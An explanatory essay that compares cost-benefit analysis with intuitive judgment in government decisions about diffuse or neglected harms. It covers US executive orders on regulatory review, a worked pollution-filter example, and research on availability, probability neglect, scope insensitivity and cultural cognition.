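# Cost-benefit analysis and intuitive judgment in public decisions about large, neglected harms

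## Two ways for a government to decide how much a harm matters

Governments cannot act against every harm, so they need a way to decide which ones deserve money and rules. One way is cost-benefit analysis, in which officials estimate a policy's effects, express them in money and compare the total gains with the total costs. The other is intuitive judgment, in which people judge how serious a harm is without explicit calculation, often led by feeling or memory. A minister who acts because voters are alarmed is relying on the voters' intuitive judgment.

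Most governments combine cost-benefit analysis with intuitive judgment, but the two can give very different answers, especially about harms that are large and easy to overlook. Air pollution, for example, kills many people, but nobody can identify which ones. A pandemic worse than any on record, or a disaster that advanced AI might cause, has no victims yet.

### The calculation, step by step

Suppose a rule makes factories filter a pollutant out of their smoke. The filters cost $500 million a year, and the rule cuts the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of the ten million people who live downwind.

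Analysts start by describing the world without the policy, which they call the baseline. It may differ from the world today. If the factories were going to replace their oldest furnaces anyway, the cleaner air from the new furnaces doesn't count as a benefit of the rule. *Consumer's Guide to Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Dudley et al., 2017), written for policymakers who read these analyses but don't produce them, lists the baseline third among the things to check, after the problem a rule is meant to solve and the alternatives to that rule. Suppose the baseline risk from the pollutant is 5 in 100,000 a year.

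Next comes the estimate of effects. With the filters the risk falls from 5 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000, so 500 expected deaths a year become 400:

10,000,000 people × 1/100,000 = 100 expected deaths prevented each year

The expected value of a policy is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added together. The rule prevents an expected 0.00001 of a death for each person downwind, which adds up to 100 deaths over ten million people. If the deaths are independent, chance alone could easily push the yearly toll 40 above or below the 400 that the analysts expect.

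Then the analysts price the effects. At $10 million for each death prevented, the benefit is $1 billion a year. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life, and they derive it from what people would pay for a small cut in their own risk of death. Here it implies that each of the ten million people would pay $100 a year to reduce that risk by 1 in 100,000.

The fourth step is discounting, which reduces future costs and benefits to their value today. It does not affect this example, because the filters save lives in the same year the factories pay for them, but it could reverse the conclusion for a pollutant that kills decades after exposure.

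Last, the analysts compare the totals. The rule brings $1 billion of benefits for $500 million of costs, a net benefit of $500 million a year. It costs $5 million for each death prevented, a figure that shows how wrong the inputs would have to be to change the answer. The rule's costs would exceed its benefits if preventing a death were worth less than $5 million, or if the filters cut the risk by less than 1 in 200,000.

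A real analysis would run the same calculations for other versions of the rule. Suppose a stricter filter costs $1.2 billion and prevents 130 deaths. Its benefits, $1.3 billion, exceed its costs, but the net benefit is only $100 million, and the 30 extra lives cost about $23 million each. A version of the rule can therefore have benefits that exceed its costs without having the largest net benefit.

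Expected value also puts very different harms on one scale. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident that would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is again 100 deaths a year, although in 99 years out of 100 nobody dies. An analyst who goes by expected value alone would spend as much to remove that risk as to prevent the 100 deaths from smoke. Many people hesitate to accept this, and they aren't obviously wrong.

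### The same rule without the arithmetic

The benefits of the filter rule are hard to judge by intuition because the harm it prevents is diffuse, meaning that it is spread so thinly over many people that no victim can be identified. Doctors record heart disease or a lung infection on the death certificate, and most people who die of those illnesses would have died of them in clean air too. After ten years, the rule has kept about a thousand people alive, none of whom know that it saved them.

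The costs fall on identifiable people. A factory owner can show reporters the invoice for the filters, and a plant that closes lays off particular workers in a particular town. To a legislator who hears from both sides, the rule can look like $500 million spent with no visible benefit.

Intuition can also favour doing too much. In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein describes how people can have the benefits of an intervention "on screen" and its costs off it. After a train crash that kills a hundred people, the public immediately demands safer signals, but few people ask how much the signals will add to fares or how many passengers will switch to the roads, which are more dangerous. The number of deaths could be the same as in the smoke example, but here people can picture the benefits of acting rather than the costs.

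### Who does this work in the United States

Much of the evidence on how cost-benefit analysis performs comes from the United States, where presidents have required it of federal agencies since 1981. Congress passes a law directing an agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to protect the public from some class of hazards, and the agency writes the detailed rules. For an expensive rule, it also writes a regulatory impact analysis, which sets out the estimated costs and benefits.

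The requirement grew out of a worry about inflation. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, agencies under Gerald Ford had to report on the inflationary impact of their proposals, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, concluded that the best way to determine that impact was to compare a proposal's costs and benefits with those of its alternatives. Jimmy Carter asked agencies to analyse the economic consequences of the main alternatives and explain their choice, but did not explicitly require a cost-benefit analysis.

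Four weeks after taking office, Ronald Reagan issued *Executive Order 12291* (Reagan, 1981), which barred agencies from regulating unless the potential benefits to society "outweigh" the potential costs and required them to pick the objectives with the largest net benefits. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It cannot override a statute, so Reagan's applied only as far as the law permitted. Agencies had to prepare a regulatory impact analysis for every "major" rule. That category included any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, a threshold the filter rule would have met five times over.

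This demand was stronger than any before it. The Cato Institute's *Harnessing Regulation* (1981) stressed that an agency now had to pass the cost-benefit test as well as run it, and objected that Reagan had not explained how an agency could do so when many benefits and costs could not be quantified. The objection was slightly overstated, since Reagan did tell agencies to describe the effects they could not express in money and to evaluate them as part of the net benefit. But it was fair, because he gave them no method for weighing these effects against those expressed in money.

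The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit inside OMB, became responsible for checking the agencies' drafts. Five years later, OIRA and the agencies were still working out the procedures, as a memorandum from OMB (1986) shows.

Bill Clinton revoked Reagan's order in 1993 and kept most of the machinery. Clinton (1993), in *Executive Order 12866*, asked for a "reasoned determination" that the benefits of a rule "justify" its costs, a softer verb than Reagan's. He told agencies to consider effects that are hard to quantify, and he included equity and the distribution of gains and losses in what they should maximise. His order also settled how the review runs:

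- OIRA has 90 days to review a significant rule. The director of OMB can extend this once, by up to 30 days, and the head of the agency can ask for more time.
- If OIRA sends a rule back, it must give written reasons.
- Once the rule is out, the agency must tell the public which changes it made at OIRA's suggestion.
- The president, or the vice president at the president's request, settles disputes that OIRA's administrator cannot resolve.

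Neither Reagan nor Clinton gave outsiders a right to sue an agency for breaking his order. Barack Obama kept Clinton's requirements and added an instruction to quantify costs and benefits "as accurately as possible", which OIRA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2011) repeats. Reagan and Clinton had both exempted independent regulatory agencies, such as the stock market regulator, from this review. Donald Trump ended that exemption in February 2025 for everything except the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, according to the amended text of the White House's *Executive Order 12866*.

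The order now covers more agencies than Clinton intended, but the analysis it calls for has become less thorough. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, argue that the second Trump administration has kept the order in force but changed what agencies do under it. Since January 2025, agencies have had to repeal ten rules for each new one and show that the savings exceed the new rule's costs, a comparison that leaves out the rules' benefits. In January 2026, the EPA issued limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines without estimating the health benefits in numbers or in money, citing the uncertainties in such estimates. If the filter rule were treated that way, the analysis would show $500 million in costs and describe the benefits to people's lungs only in words.

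Fraas and his co-authors firmly support cost-benefit analysis and wrote in protest, but they concede that earlier administrations also issued priority rules without adequate analysis. The tension has existed since 1981, because the office that checks the analysis works for the president whose rules it is checking.

### Two claims and three questions

The best-known defence of cost-benefit analysis comes from Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran OIRA under Obama. He thinks the psychological argument for it is better than economists' usual argument that it guards against waste. In his account, people judge risks by rules of thumb, become alarmed when others are, look at problems one at a time and react strongly to whatever frightens them. An explicit account of costs and benefits corrects for these tendencies. He adds that people can agree to use the method without agreeing on a theory behind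 it, or believing that willingness to pay should settle every social question.

Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002) take the opposite view in *Pricing the Priceless*, calling the method's use in environmental policy "deeply flawed" and saying that it repeatedly produces "biased and misleading results". If they are right about the bias, hiring more careful analysts will not help much, because the errors would lean the same way each time. They also object to pricing itself. In their view, an agency that puts a dollar figure on deaths from pollution sets up a kind of market in human lives without the consent of the people whose lives are being priced.

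A person can believe much of both claims, because the question "Should governments use cost-benefit analysis?" combines three questions that can have different answers.

One choice is whether to count the deaths and costs. An agency that counts would report that the filters prevent about 100 deaths a year at a cost of $500 million, and could stop there without putting a dollar value on the deaths. Its report would show a legislator that the smoke kills as many people as the train crash. Much of Sunstein's psychological argument requires only this count, because a person who has misjudged the size of a risk needs only the right number to correct the mistake.

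Another question is whether to put a price on preventing a death. Without the $10 million figure, the analysis can't show that the filters are worth buying, and most of Heinzerling and Ackerman's moral complaint is about this pricing. Defenders of pricing reply that a government that rejects the filter rule because of its cost has declined to pay $5 million to prevent a death, whether or not it wrote the figure down, and one that adopts the rule has agreed to pay at least that much. This reply has some force, but less than the people who use it tend to suppose. An official price applies to every rule the agency writes, while a price that an observer works out from one decision doesn't bind anyone in the next, so critics may reasonably object more to the official price.

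Some defenders of cost-benefit analysis accept that the total shouldn't always decide. In *Costs and Benefits*, a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein writes that efficiency is "hardly the only goal" of regulation. He says citizens might choose to protect an endangered species at a net loss, and that a rule that helps poor people might be worthwhile even if rich people lose somewhat more than the poor gain.

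The two executive orders differ on the same point. Suppose analysts value each prevented death at $4.5 million, so the filters bring $450 million in benefits and cost $500 million. Suppose also that the people downwind are poor and the factories' owners are not. Reagan's order would have required the agency to drop the rule unless it could find another $50 million in benefits among the effects it had not priced. Clinton's order would allow the agency to adopt the rule after reporting the $50 million net loss and explaining who gains and who pays.

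## How intuitive judgment misjudges the size of harms

People who judge a harm without calculating can be wrong about how often it happens. Even when they know the odds or the number of victims, they can give those figures too little weight. Psychologists and economists have tested for these errors since the 1970s, and some of their best-known results have held up better than others.

### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

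When people don't know how common something is, they often judge by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. It is usually a fair guide, because common events leave more memories than rare ones, but it misleads when an event is memorable for some other reason.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and asked which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Most of the students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which in fact killed about 20 times as many.

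In a further experiment, the researchers asked 74 other students how many Americans died of each cause in a year. To give them a sense of scale, they told about half of the students that car accidents killed 50,000 people. That group's typical answers were often wrong by a factor of ten or more:

| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Students' typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
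| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students' estimates of how many people die from each cause were too close together. They put botulism far too high and heart disease far too low, as they might if they started from a middling number and didn't adjust it enough. That doesn't explain why they also ranked causes in the wrong order. Diabetes killed twice as many people as homicide, but the students thought homicide killed about four times as many as diabetes.

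Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage distorted people's estimates of how common different causes of death are. In 184 days of the local newspaper, they counted 278 reported deaths from homicide, 29 from suicide and none from diabetes, although suicide was more common than homicide. They also explained the bias to a new group of students and asked them to correct for it, but the students' estimates were no better.

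Textbooks have since taught that people overestimate dramatic deaths because the media dwell on them. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, looked for replications and found two, one German and one Swiss, that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates for the same causes of death. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in Germany, Switzerland and the United States, but only the Americans, surveyed in the 1970s, overestimated them. The pooled estimates were about seven times more likely if drama made no difference than if it did. When Pachur added eight more sets of estimates, the evidence still favored no difference but was no longer conclusive.

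Pachur's results still support a form of availability. In all three countries, people's estimates tracked the deaths they could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances. Those deaths are a better sample than the ones in the news, but they leave out the harms that matter most here. Hardly anyone can name an acquaintance who died of air pollution, and disasters that have never happened have no victims to recall.

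People also take a danger less seriously as their memory of it fades, even when the danger remains. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein notes that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then steadily declines. People who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy flood insurance if there has been no flood recently.

### Reacting to the outcome and ignoring the odds

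Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while giving little weight to how likely it is. It differs from relying on availability, which can lead someone to misjudge the probability.

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a $20 penalty, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Other people imagined a short, painful but harmless electric shock instead. The median answers were:

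| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid the $20 penalty | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the chance rose 99-fold, from 1% to 99%, the amount people said they would pay to avoid the $20 penalty rose 18-fold, while the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents. The answers about money came much closer to expected value, though people still offered more than the 20-cent expected loss from a 1% chance of losing $20. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that people are less sensitive to probability when an outcome stirs their feelings.

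Sunstein tried the idea on a question the EPA was then facing, how much arsenic to allow in drinking water. He asked 83 law students for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk, which was 1 in 1,000,000 for some and 1 in 100,000 for others. Some of the students read only that the risk was of cancer, while the rest read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". The average answers were:

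| Risk removed | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

A tenfold increase in the risk raised the average payment by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the vivid one. Sunstein calls this difference "highly suggestive", but it was not statistically significant, and in dollars the two increases were nearly the same, about $123 and $108. The study better supports the simpler finding that, across both descriptions, ten times the risk only slightly more than doubled what the students would pay.

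*A shocking experiment* (2007) also casts doubt on the special role of emotion. It had people choose between lotteries that could end in a real electric shock. The participants misjudged the weight of probabilities about as much as people in earlier studies had with money. This suggests that people handle probabilities badly in general, and that fear may not make them much worse at it. The result doesn't quite contradict Rottenstreich and Hsee, because odds are easier to judge when two lotteries sit side by side than when a person sees one number alone.

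Fear seems not to increase with the probability of harm. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) discusses experiments in which people waited through a countdown for a possible shock. Their bodily reaction was stronger when the possible shock was stronger, but not when it was more likely.

Neglecting probability can also make people ignore a danger. In insurance experiments that Sunstein describes, people treated a risk below some threshold as zero, and would pay far more than the expected loss to insure against a risk above it. In another study, researchers told people that the chance of dying in an accident on a single car trip was 0.00000025, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Yet someone who makes 40,000 such trips in a lifetime has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying on one of them.

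Sunstein points out that one person may sensibly ignore a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, but that regulators should not ignore it if 200 million people face it. At that rate, about 400 of them would die.

### Paying the same for more victims

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to place nearly the same value on preventing a harm regardless of how many people or animals it affects. The standard example comes from William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), who asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. People who read that 2,000 birds were at risk offered $80 on average, while those who read 20,000 offered $78 and those who read 200,000 offered $88.

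Answers like these would be a poor guide to policy. If 100 million households paid what they said they would, the country would spend $4 million a bird to save 2,000 birds but only $44,000 a bird to save 200,000. Officials who relied on these answers could justify a huge programme for a small spill but almost no extra spending on one a hundred times as large.

One reply is that people have limited budgets. A reader of *Scope insensitivity*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, pointed out that someone who would give $100 to save 10 swans can't give $1 million to save 100,000. Budget limits are a good reason not to expect payments to rise a hundredfold, but they are a weaker explanation of why payments barely rose, because the average respondent would have had to reach their limit at about $80.

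The survey's design is a bigger problem. Respondents read that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population, that 20,000 were "less than 1%" and that 200,000 were "about 2%", so anyone who went by the percentages saw three small numbers. Exxon also commissioned the research after its tanker, the Exxon Valdez, spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The company expected lawsuits, in which surveys of this kind could raise the damages it had to pay.

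Other surveys have given mixed results. Peter Diamond and colleagues (1993) found no significant difference in what people would pay to protect wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. But *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a review of surveys that ask people what they would pay for things without a market price, disputes the claim that people generally ignore scope. It counts more than 30 tests that asked separate groups about different amounts. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic. Their main analysis gave no clear answer.

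Complete indifference to numbers therefore looks like the exception. But a survey passes a scope test if respondents say they would pay detectably more for a larger benefit, even if the increase is far less than proportional. This lack of proportion also affects some of the surveys that economists use to value preventing deaths.

### How private errors become public policy

Timur Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how one person's misjudgment of a risk can spread to enough people to affect policy. A frightening case reaches the news. People who know little about the risk take other people's alarm as evidence, and some who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Each new expression of concern makes the case easier to recall, which alarms more people, until politicians respond. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability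 cascade, and add that activists, companies and officials sometimes start one on purpose.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around an old chemical dump. In 1978 residents led by Lois Gibbs demanded that the government move them out, and the press covered their story. By the end of 1980, officials had moved hundreds of families, and Congress had passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites across the country. Kuran and Sunstein argue that nobody ever showed that the dump had seriously damaged the residents' health.

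Whether Love Canal's residents overestimated the danger is open to dispute. In 1978 they had no way of knowing how dangerous the chemicals were. Vianna and Polan (1984), in *Incidence of Low Birth Weight among Love Canal Residents*, found an excess of underweight babies in one part of the neighbourhood during the years of dumping. An availability cascade, in which repeated discussion makes a risk seem greater, better explains how one neighbourhood's dump came to set a national priority than why its residents were afraid.

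The case of Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, is also less clear than it first looks. In February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an environmental group's estimate of how many children would get cancer from it. Schools stopped serving apples, sales fell, and within months the manufacturer withdrew Alar from use on food. The EPA thought the risk was much smaller than the group claimed, but it had already announced plans to ban the chemical, and the panic sped up that process.

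Pachur's findings weaken one part of this theory, because his German and Swiss respondents did not take their estimates of frequency from the media. But he leaves open whether coverage affects how much people worry, and worry alone can create a demand for action. In experiments that Sunstein reports, researchers compared people's reactions to radiation from nuclear waste and to radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses. People felt far more threatened by the waste, even when the risks were identical. The difference in outrage had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

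The EPA found a similar gap in its own priorities. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 of its senior managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems by the harm each was still doing, and compared their rankings with opinion polls. They placed indoor radon among the worst cancer risks and rated hazardous waste sites as a medium or low risk overall. The public worried a lot about waste sites and little about indoor air, and the EPA's efforts matched the public's priorities more closely than its staff's. The staff's rankings relied heavily on professional judgment and patchy data, so they were not a full calculation.

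Global warming was another serious problem that the EPA's staff thought got too little of the agency's effort. *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* (Sunstein, 2006) examines the public's neglect of it by comparing Americans' reactions to climate change and to terrorism. The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave everyone a picture of what terrorists could do. Climate change had no comparable event when Sunstein wrote, so the same tendency that made people overreact to a waste dump left them calm about a much larger danger.

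His second reason is that Americans would pay to cut emissions now, while many of the benefits would go to people in other countries and later generations. A voter could estimate the damage correctly and still not want to pay to protect strangers, and better information would not change that voter's mind.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who worked on the 1978 study of causes of death, came to believe that the public and the experts often disagree because they mean different things by "risk". He and his colleagues asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a community club and professional risk assessors to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The students and the League members put nuclear power first, the club members put it eighth, and the experts put it much lower. The experts ranked surgery, swimming and X-rays higher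 than the other groups did.

The students and League members gave Slovic's team very low estimates of how many people nuclear power killed in an ordinary year, but many of them thought that a disastrous year could bring enormous losses. In later work, Slovic found that people rate a hazard as riskier when they dread it, can't control it, think it could kill many people at once, or see the danger fall on people who get none of the benefits. A count of expected deaths omits these factors. He concluded that experts and the public must each "respect the insights and intelligence of the other".

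His account explains several of the results above. A company or a government imposes nuclear waste on people, whereas radon comes out of the ground, so people may reasonably resent the waste more even if the two are equally deadly. The EPA's staff had deliberately left fairness and choice out of their rankings, which could explain some of their disagreement with the public about waste sites. Sunstein's students may have offered more to avoid the "gruesome" cancer simply because a more painful death is worse. Some people would spend more to prevent one accident that kills 10,000 than to prevent the same number of deaths spread over a century, because the accident could destroy a whole town.

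Other results are plainly errors. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked which of two causes killed more people, and concern for fairness can't justify choosing accidents over strokes when strokes killed more. Dread also doesn't explain why people would pay almost as much to avoid a 1% chance of a shock as a 99% chance. Dread should raise both payments, but people should still pay many times more to avoid the 99% chance. Sunstein makes this argument against the idea that the public has a "rival rationality". He accepts that people care about suffering and unfairness, but thinks much of their disagreement with experts comes from neglecting probability.

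His argument does not fully account for worry being unpleasant in itself, a gap he partly acknowledges. The countdown experiments suggest that people react just as strongly to an unlikely shock as to a likely one, so someone who offers $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock may be paying mostly to avoid worrying during the wait. A government could likewise be right to spend something on calming a fear it considers exaggerated, if the spending works.

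Slovic's findings do much less to justify neglect. People who live downwind of a factory did not choose to breathe its smoke, can't control it, and may get none of the profits. By the standards Slovic found people using, their deaths should weigh more heavily than in a simple count, yet the public tends to overlook this kind of harm.

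## Whether doing the calculation corrects the judgment

An analyst can estimate how many people factory smoke kills without being able to picture any of them. Much of Sunstein's psychological case for cost-benefit analysis depends on this. In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein names six kinds of error that the method should counteract, and each has a matching part in the calculation:

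| Error | Part of the analysis that should correct it |
|---|---|
| Judging a risk by rules of thumb, such as how easily examples come to mind | Estimating effects from records and studies |
| Copying other people's alarm, or hiding doubts about it | Checking the evidence before the agency acts |
| Seeing the benefits of a rule and missing its costs, or the reverse | Listing both and comparing the totals |
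| Ignoring the side effects of a single intervention | Tracing the effects beyond the original problem |
| Looking at each problem in isolation | Using the same units for every rule |
| Reacting to a frightening outcome whatever its odds | Multiplying the outcome by its probability |

After a fatal train crash, an agency that followed these steps would estimate how often such crashes happen and count higher fares and extra road deaths against new signals. It might still order the signals, but for a reason other than the crash.

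### Better numbers and a common price

Christiansen (2018), in *On the Cognitive Argument for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argues that Sunstein's case contains two separate arguments. He accepts the argument for estimating a policy's effects, because estimates correct false beliefs about the size of risks and draw attention to costs that people overlook. He rejects the argument for putting a price on those effects, which is that without a common price, governments spend very different amounts to prevent a death in different settings.

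Suppose a government spends $2 million for each death it prevents on the roads and $50 million for each death it prevents from pesticides in food. If it moved $100 million from food safety to road safety, two more people would die from pesticides and 50 fewer would die on the roads. Anyone who wants only to save as many lives as possible would move the money.

Christiansen argues that refusing to move money from pesticide control to road safety need not be a mistake in reasoning. Rationality requires people to choose effective means to their goals, and saving the most lives may not be their only goal. Citizens might think a government owes more protection to people who unknowingly eat a pesticide than to people who choose to drive. On this view the two cases aren't alike, so spending different amounts on them doesn't break the rule that like cases deserve like treatment.

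He is right that unequal spending doesn't prove an error. But it can arise because separate agencies work under separate laws, without anyone having decided that a death from pesticides is 25 times worse than a death on the road. If officials can't explain the difference, they have probably made a mistake. They can discover this by comparing the cost per death prevented, which doesn't require an official price for a life. Sunstein's psychological argument is therefore a strong reason to count the deaths a policy would prevent, but governments need a further reason to put a price on them.

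### Disagreements that better numbers don't settle

Paul Slovic's work on dread and fairness had already suggested that the public's view of a risk depends on more than a guess at the number of deaths. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) took this further in *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*. In the book, Sunstein proposed giving more power over risk to experts whom politicians can't easily pressure. Kahan and colleagues accused him of treating the public as an "irrational weigher" who tries to add up costs and benefits and gets the sum wrong.

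In Kahan and colleagues' model, called cultural cognition, people judge a risk by how well the activity behind it fits their idea of a good society. Someone who admires private enterprise and respects established authority will tend to think industry is safe, since admitting a danger would invite the government to interfere, while someone who distrusts wealth and hierarchy will tend to think it is dangerous. They say this explains why people differ so much over risk, why experts disagree with each other, and why the political fights are so bitter. If they are right, a cost-benefit analysis removes factual errors from the law but also separates the law from citizens' views of what their society should be like.

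Surprisingly, they add that this separation might be the best defence of Sunstein's programme, because a divided country can live more easily with an argument about parts per million than with one about whose way of life the government endorses.

Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural cognition comes from the same mental limits he had already described. He argues that people fear some things that aren't dangerous and neglect others that are, and that culture is one of the ways this happens. Most people can't check for themselves whether a chemical causes cancer, so they believe the people around them. He thinks a democratic government should respond to its citizens' values but not to their factual mistakes.

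Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that worldviews shape experts' assessments too, and that officials committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss what the public believes. Slovic and his colleagues had found some evidence for the point about experts in surveys of toxicologists during the 1990s. Toxicologists in industry rated chemicals as less dangerous than those at universities did.

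The two sides make different predictions about what happens when people reason carefully. If disagreement comes from hasty thinking, people who are good with numbers should converge on the evidence. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, an experiment that the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) traces back to the dispute over *Laws of Fear*. They showed Americans the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

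| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the patients who used the cream, 75% improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the cream seems to have done harm. But the largest number, 223, makes it look effective. Fewer than half of the participants got the answer right, and those who were better with numbers were more likely to, whatever their politics.

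Other participants saw the same kind of table, relabelled to show whether crime had fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers usually found the right answer when it suited their politics (in favour of gun control for liberals, against it for conservatives). Skill helped them very little when the right answer went against their politics, so the most numerate people were the most divided.

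A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) cast doubt on the claim that numerical skill makes the division worse. Even without that claim, the experiment is a problem for Sunstein, because many participants misread the correct figures they were given. The problem is smaller on subjects that haven't become political. Americans don't divide by culture over artificial sweeteners or radiation from mobile phones, and people who know more science tend to agree with the scientists on those subjects.

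Kahan's theory also explains how people form a belief, but it doesn't show that the belief deserves any weight. A voter who thinks a factory is harmless because he admires its owner is still wrong if the factory kills 100 people a year. An agency should tell him so, although it shouldn't expect the number to change his mind.

### What happens when people calculate

*Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) found that people who stopped to think gave less to a single appealing victim, but no more to large numbers of people they couldn't see. Participants received $5 for filling in a survey and were then invited to give some of it to a charity. Some read about Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read statistics about millions of people short of food in Africa.

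In one version of the experiment, the researchers told some participants that people usually give more to identified victims. The average gift to Rokia fell from $2.83 to $1.36, while the average gift to the statistical victims hardly changed, from $1.17 to $1.26. In another version, some participants solved arithmetic problems before reading the appeal and others answered questions about their feelings. Those who did the arithmetic gave Rokia about half as much as the others did, and gifts to the statistical victims again didn't rise to make up the difference.

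These results suggest that calculation can remove the extra sympathy people feel for one child without making them care more about a diffuse harm to millions. But the original effect may be weak. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined earlier studies and found that identifying a victim raised giving only slightly, and Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) found no effect when they repeated part of the experiment with about a thousand people. The arithmetic problems, such as one about the speed of an object, also had nothing to do with hunger. A cost-benefit analyst calculates how many people a policy would save, which might affect readers differently.

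Comparison seems to help more than calculation alone. Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one offered $24 for the smaller dictionary and $20 for the larger. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger. A torn cover is easy to judge on its own, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000.

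The same reversal appears with public causes. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2002), Sunstein, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and their colleagues discuss people who would give more to protect threatened animals than to prevent skin cancer among farm workers when they considered each cause alone, but favoured the farm workers when they considered both. Caviola and colleagues (2014) similarly found that people judging a single charity cared about how little it spent on administration, while people comparing two charities cared more about how many lives each one saved.

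This supports the part of Sunstein's argument about seeing cases in isolation. It also suggests that an agency could easily improve decisions by showing ministers its proposed rule beside several others, with the deaths each would prevent and what each would cost. Sunstein has since acknowledged a risk, which is that comparison can draw attention to a difference that hardly matters. For example, a shopper who compares two televisions in a store may pay for a sharper picture that she would never notice at home.

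People may also punish whoever does the calculation. In 1973 an engineer at General Motors estimated that fires in its cars killed up to 500 people a year, valued each life at $200,000, and divided the total by 41 million cars to get about $2.40 a car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury saw his memo and ordered the company to pay $4.9 billion to six people burned when a drunk driver hit their Chevrolet. The judge later cut the award to about $1.2 billion.

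In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react to a company's cost-benefit analysis. He asked several hundred adults who were eligible for jury service to judge a car company that had decided against a safety improvement. Those told that the company had compared the improvement's cost with the lives at stake judged it more harshly than those told it had done no such analysis. Penalties were larger still when the company had put a higher value on each life, even though this showed more concern for safety. Viscusi thinks the higher value gave jurors a larger number to start from when they chose the penalty.

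Jurors might defend punishing a company more for having analyzed the risk, since a company that knows its design will kill people and sells it anyway seems worse than one that never thought about it. But that doesn't explain why they should punish a company more for valuing life more highly. Their reaction also gives companies a reason not to write down the analysis, or not to do it at all.

Hesitation alone can also look bad. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) described a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for a boy's life-saving transplant and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. Agency officials may face less anger than General Motors did, because they aren't protecting a company's profits. But they still work for politicians who know that putting a price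 on a child's life would sound bad on the news.

### The analysts' own errors

Regulators may make the same mistakes as the public. Cooper (2012), in *Behavioral Economics and Biased Regulators*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, describes how hindsight could make officials think a company should have foreseen a data breach. Optimism could lead them to expect too much from their own rule, and attachment to the status quo could stop them from dropping an old one.

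Cooper is most convincing on how a case begins. Officials usually hear about a problem from someone who wants them to act on it. If they form a view at that point and interpret later evidence in light of it, they will intervene too often. A business that keeps making such mistakes loses money, but an agency may not find out for years whether its rule worked, and by then the people who wrote it have often left.

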